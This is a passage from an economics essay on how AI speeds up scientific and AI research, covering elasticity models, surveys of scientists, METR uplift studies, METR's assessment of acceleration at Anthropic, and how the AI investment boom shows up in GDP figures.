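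A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is poor evidence about $\sigma$. In Benjamin Jones's model, the best quantity of each task is proportional to $c^{-\sigma}$, where $c$ is its cost. If hypotheses become 100 times cheaper, a laboratory should produce ten times as many per experiment as before at $\sigma=0.5$ and 100 times as many at $\sigma=1$, so the backlog grows in both cases and grows more when substitution is easier. Laboratory budgets are a better test. As hypotheses get cheaper, the share spent on experiments should rise if the tasks are complements ($\sigma<1$) and fall if they are substitutes ($\sigma>1$).

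The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. It also relies on the scientists' own estimates of time saved and has no comparison group of similar scientists without AI. Long before AI, scientists already thought of more experiments than they could run.

Seven hours a week is a fairly modest gain. A scientist who now does 40 hours of work in 33 can do 21 percent more research in the same time. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the savings on checking AI's work, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, losing a quarter of them lowers the gain to 15 percent. Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well.

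Records of what scientists ask AI to do fit this picture. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of those surveyed, 98 percent expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who signed up for an AI plan are not a neutral sample.

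Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, covers 207,000 research sessions. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the main results. Anthropic used a language model to rate how well AI could do each research task. Scientists used Claude on the top fifth of tasks two to four times as much as the time those tasks take would suggest. They hardly used it on the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. They also used it little for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks that 528 researchers in a separate survey rated as most important.

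In Anthropic's economic model, today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every stage that isn't physical could raise it up to 15- or 16-fold. These numbers are scenarios, so they aren't evidence for the kind of model that produced them. They do suggest that scientists get less from AI than it could provide, since even a doubling is far above the 15 to 21 percent increase the survey implies. Part of that gap reflects the choice of fields, because statistics and computer science need very little laboratory work.

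The Google survey also gives mixed evidence on whether AI makes research more adventurous. Scientists report a shift towards safer questions, as Joshua Gans's models predict for moderately capable AI. But they also report more insights from other fields, which seems closer to the combining of distant ideas in Bazzichi and colleagues' model. There isn't much evidence for either view yet.

### Task speed, researcher output and AI progress

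People discussing AI laboratories often conflate how much faster a researcher finishes a task, how much more research each person does, and how much faster AI improves. These quantities can differ greatly.

Take a laboratory in which coding and data analysis fill 40 percent of researchers' time, and suppose AI makes both ten times faster. Researchers spend the time they save on their other tasks. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, output per researcher is multiplied by

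$$\left[0.6+0.4\times10^{-0.39}\right]^{-\frac{1}{0.39}}\approx2.0$$

If nothing else limits the laboratory and $\lambda=1$, its software progress also doubles. Better software accounts for only about half of recent AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest, so the overall pace rises by half. Progress rises much less if the laboratory also lacks compute for experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, research labour then has an exponent of one third, so doubling it multiplies progress by only $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$.

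| | Experiments don't limit progress | Experiments limit progress |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of coding and data analysis | 10 times | 10 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Pace of software progress | 2.0 times | 1.26 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.5 times | 1.13 times |

AI could make coding at a laboratory ten times faster while the laboratory's AI progress speeds up by only 13 percent.

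### Experiments on individual tasks

The best-designed studies measure the speed of single tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

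Random assignment makes it unlikely that better programmers chose the better model. But the study compared one AI with another, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI, which could be much larger. The task also had a clear score and quick feedback, which suit AI well. Reaching the same result in 55 percent of the time doesn't make the final result 1.8 times as good. Improvements to a script get harder to find, so the final scripts might differ only slightly.

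A 2025 METR study found that experienced open-source programmers took about 20 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. The study used AI tools from February to June 2025, so it is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. METR started a larger study in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that its data were unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained the most from it.

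The bias can be large. Suppose AI makes half of all programmers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the faster half refuses to take part, the study measures a gain of 20 percent and misses most of the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The fixed-task design avoids these refusals because everyone gets an AI.

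### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is speeding up their research. The most useful outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

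METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by the company's AECI benchmark scores (EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026)). Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

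The estimate is highly uncertain, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks have clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

If progress were now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI would have added 0.72 times the old pace. If software used to supply half of all progress and AI sped up nothing else, software progress would now have to be about 2.4 times as fast as before. At $\sigma=0.61$, AI would need to have made at least 29 percent of the original research work free, or 65 percent if compute for experiments limits progress.

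Anthropic's own figure for the share of work that Claude leads, 26 percent, is close to the 29 percent, but this doesn't rule out a limit from experiments. If that 26 percent took no time, the overall pace would rise to 1.6 times without such a limit and to 1.15 times with one. Both values lie within METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, so the data can't yet settle whether experiments limit progress, the question on which forecasts of an intelligence explosion most depend. Neither calculation includes the possibility that people also work faster on the tasks they still lead.

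The acceleration also doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, since Anthropic has been adding chips and staff, and any task model predicts at least a one-time acceleration when AI takes over more research. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

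### Investment and productivity in GDP

Leading AI companies are investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Spending on that scale can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive.

Task models describe the productivity gain from AI, in which the same people and machines produce more because AI does some of the work. Construction spending raises GDP separately, because the work of builders and electricians on a data centre counts towards GDP even if the data centre is never used.

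Spending on data centres adds less to GDP if much of the money goes on imports. Suppose a company spends \$10 billion on a data centre, including \$7 billion on imported chips. GDP counts only what the country produces, so the project adds at most \$3 billion. It adds less if the builders would otherwise have built houses.

Construction also adds to growth only while it is rising. If domestic spending on data centres goes from 0.5 to 0.8 percent of GDP in a year, it can add 0.3 points to growth that year, but if it then stays at 0.8 percent, it adds nothing the next year. Higher productivity growth, by contrast, would keep making the economy richer without a further rise in spending.

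The two effects are eventually linked, because a finished data centre is part of the capital stock. Its chips can then run AI that answers customers' questions or writes software, and imported chips add to output just as domestic ones do. Growth accounting will attribute much of this gain to capital rather than to TFP. TFP therefore leaves out part of AI's effect, and GDP during the boom includes some building work that could be mistaken for that effect.

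The investment boom fits models such as GATE, in which investors spend heavily on computing because they expect high returns. But it is evidence about investors' expectations, which can be wrong, as many were when investors spent heavily on telecoms cables in the 1990s. It provides almost no evidence about $\sigma$ or the automated share.

### From faster coding to finished software

Slow adoption can delay productivity gains, but bottlenecks also appear in firms that already use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at each firm after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. This is stronger evidence than a survey, although firms may adopt AI just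 when they are changing in other ways.

Both coding assistants and AI agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, this was because code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

Ordinary task models predict that review will become the bottleneck when coding gets faster, but they assume that reviewing a piece of code stays as easy as before. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can also change the quality of the code. Suppose an update used to take three hours to write and one hour to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour. If review still takes an hour, the team produces twice as many updates. If review now takes an hour and a half, it produces only 1.6 times as many, because AI has made people slower at the task they still do. None of the main growth models includes this effect. Better AI could reverse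 it by writing cleaner code or doing the reviews itself.

### How much the GDP figures can rule out

Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, so small effects take a long time to detect. Suppose these variations have a standard deviation of one percentage point and we know what growth would have been without AI. An average over $n$ years then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$ points. For an extra $g$ points of growth to be twice the standard error, we need $4/g^2$ years of data:

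| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | about 800 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | 9 |
| Anthropic, before adjusting for failures and bottlenecks | 1.8 points | 2 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | 2.2 points at first | 1 |

An extra two points of growth would show up in GDP figures after about a year. But the figures can't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from Aghion and Bunel's until well into the 2030s. They are even less useful for testing Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, in which growth rises by only half a point by 2075.

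Small gains at first would also be compatible with explosive growth later. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating software research alone leaves GDP growth unchanged however fast AI improves, and in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario the difference between a finite and an infinite future appears only after decades. Economists would need to watch how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks, especially in chip research and physical work, to tell these models apart before GDP changes. The mathematics results show that this can happen within months in one field, but mathematics is also where the models made it most likely.
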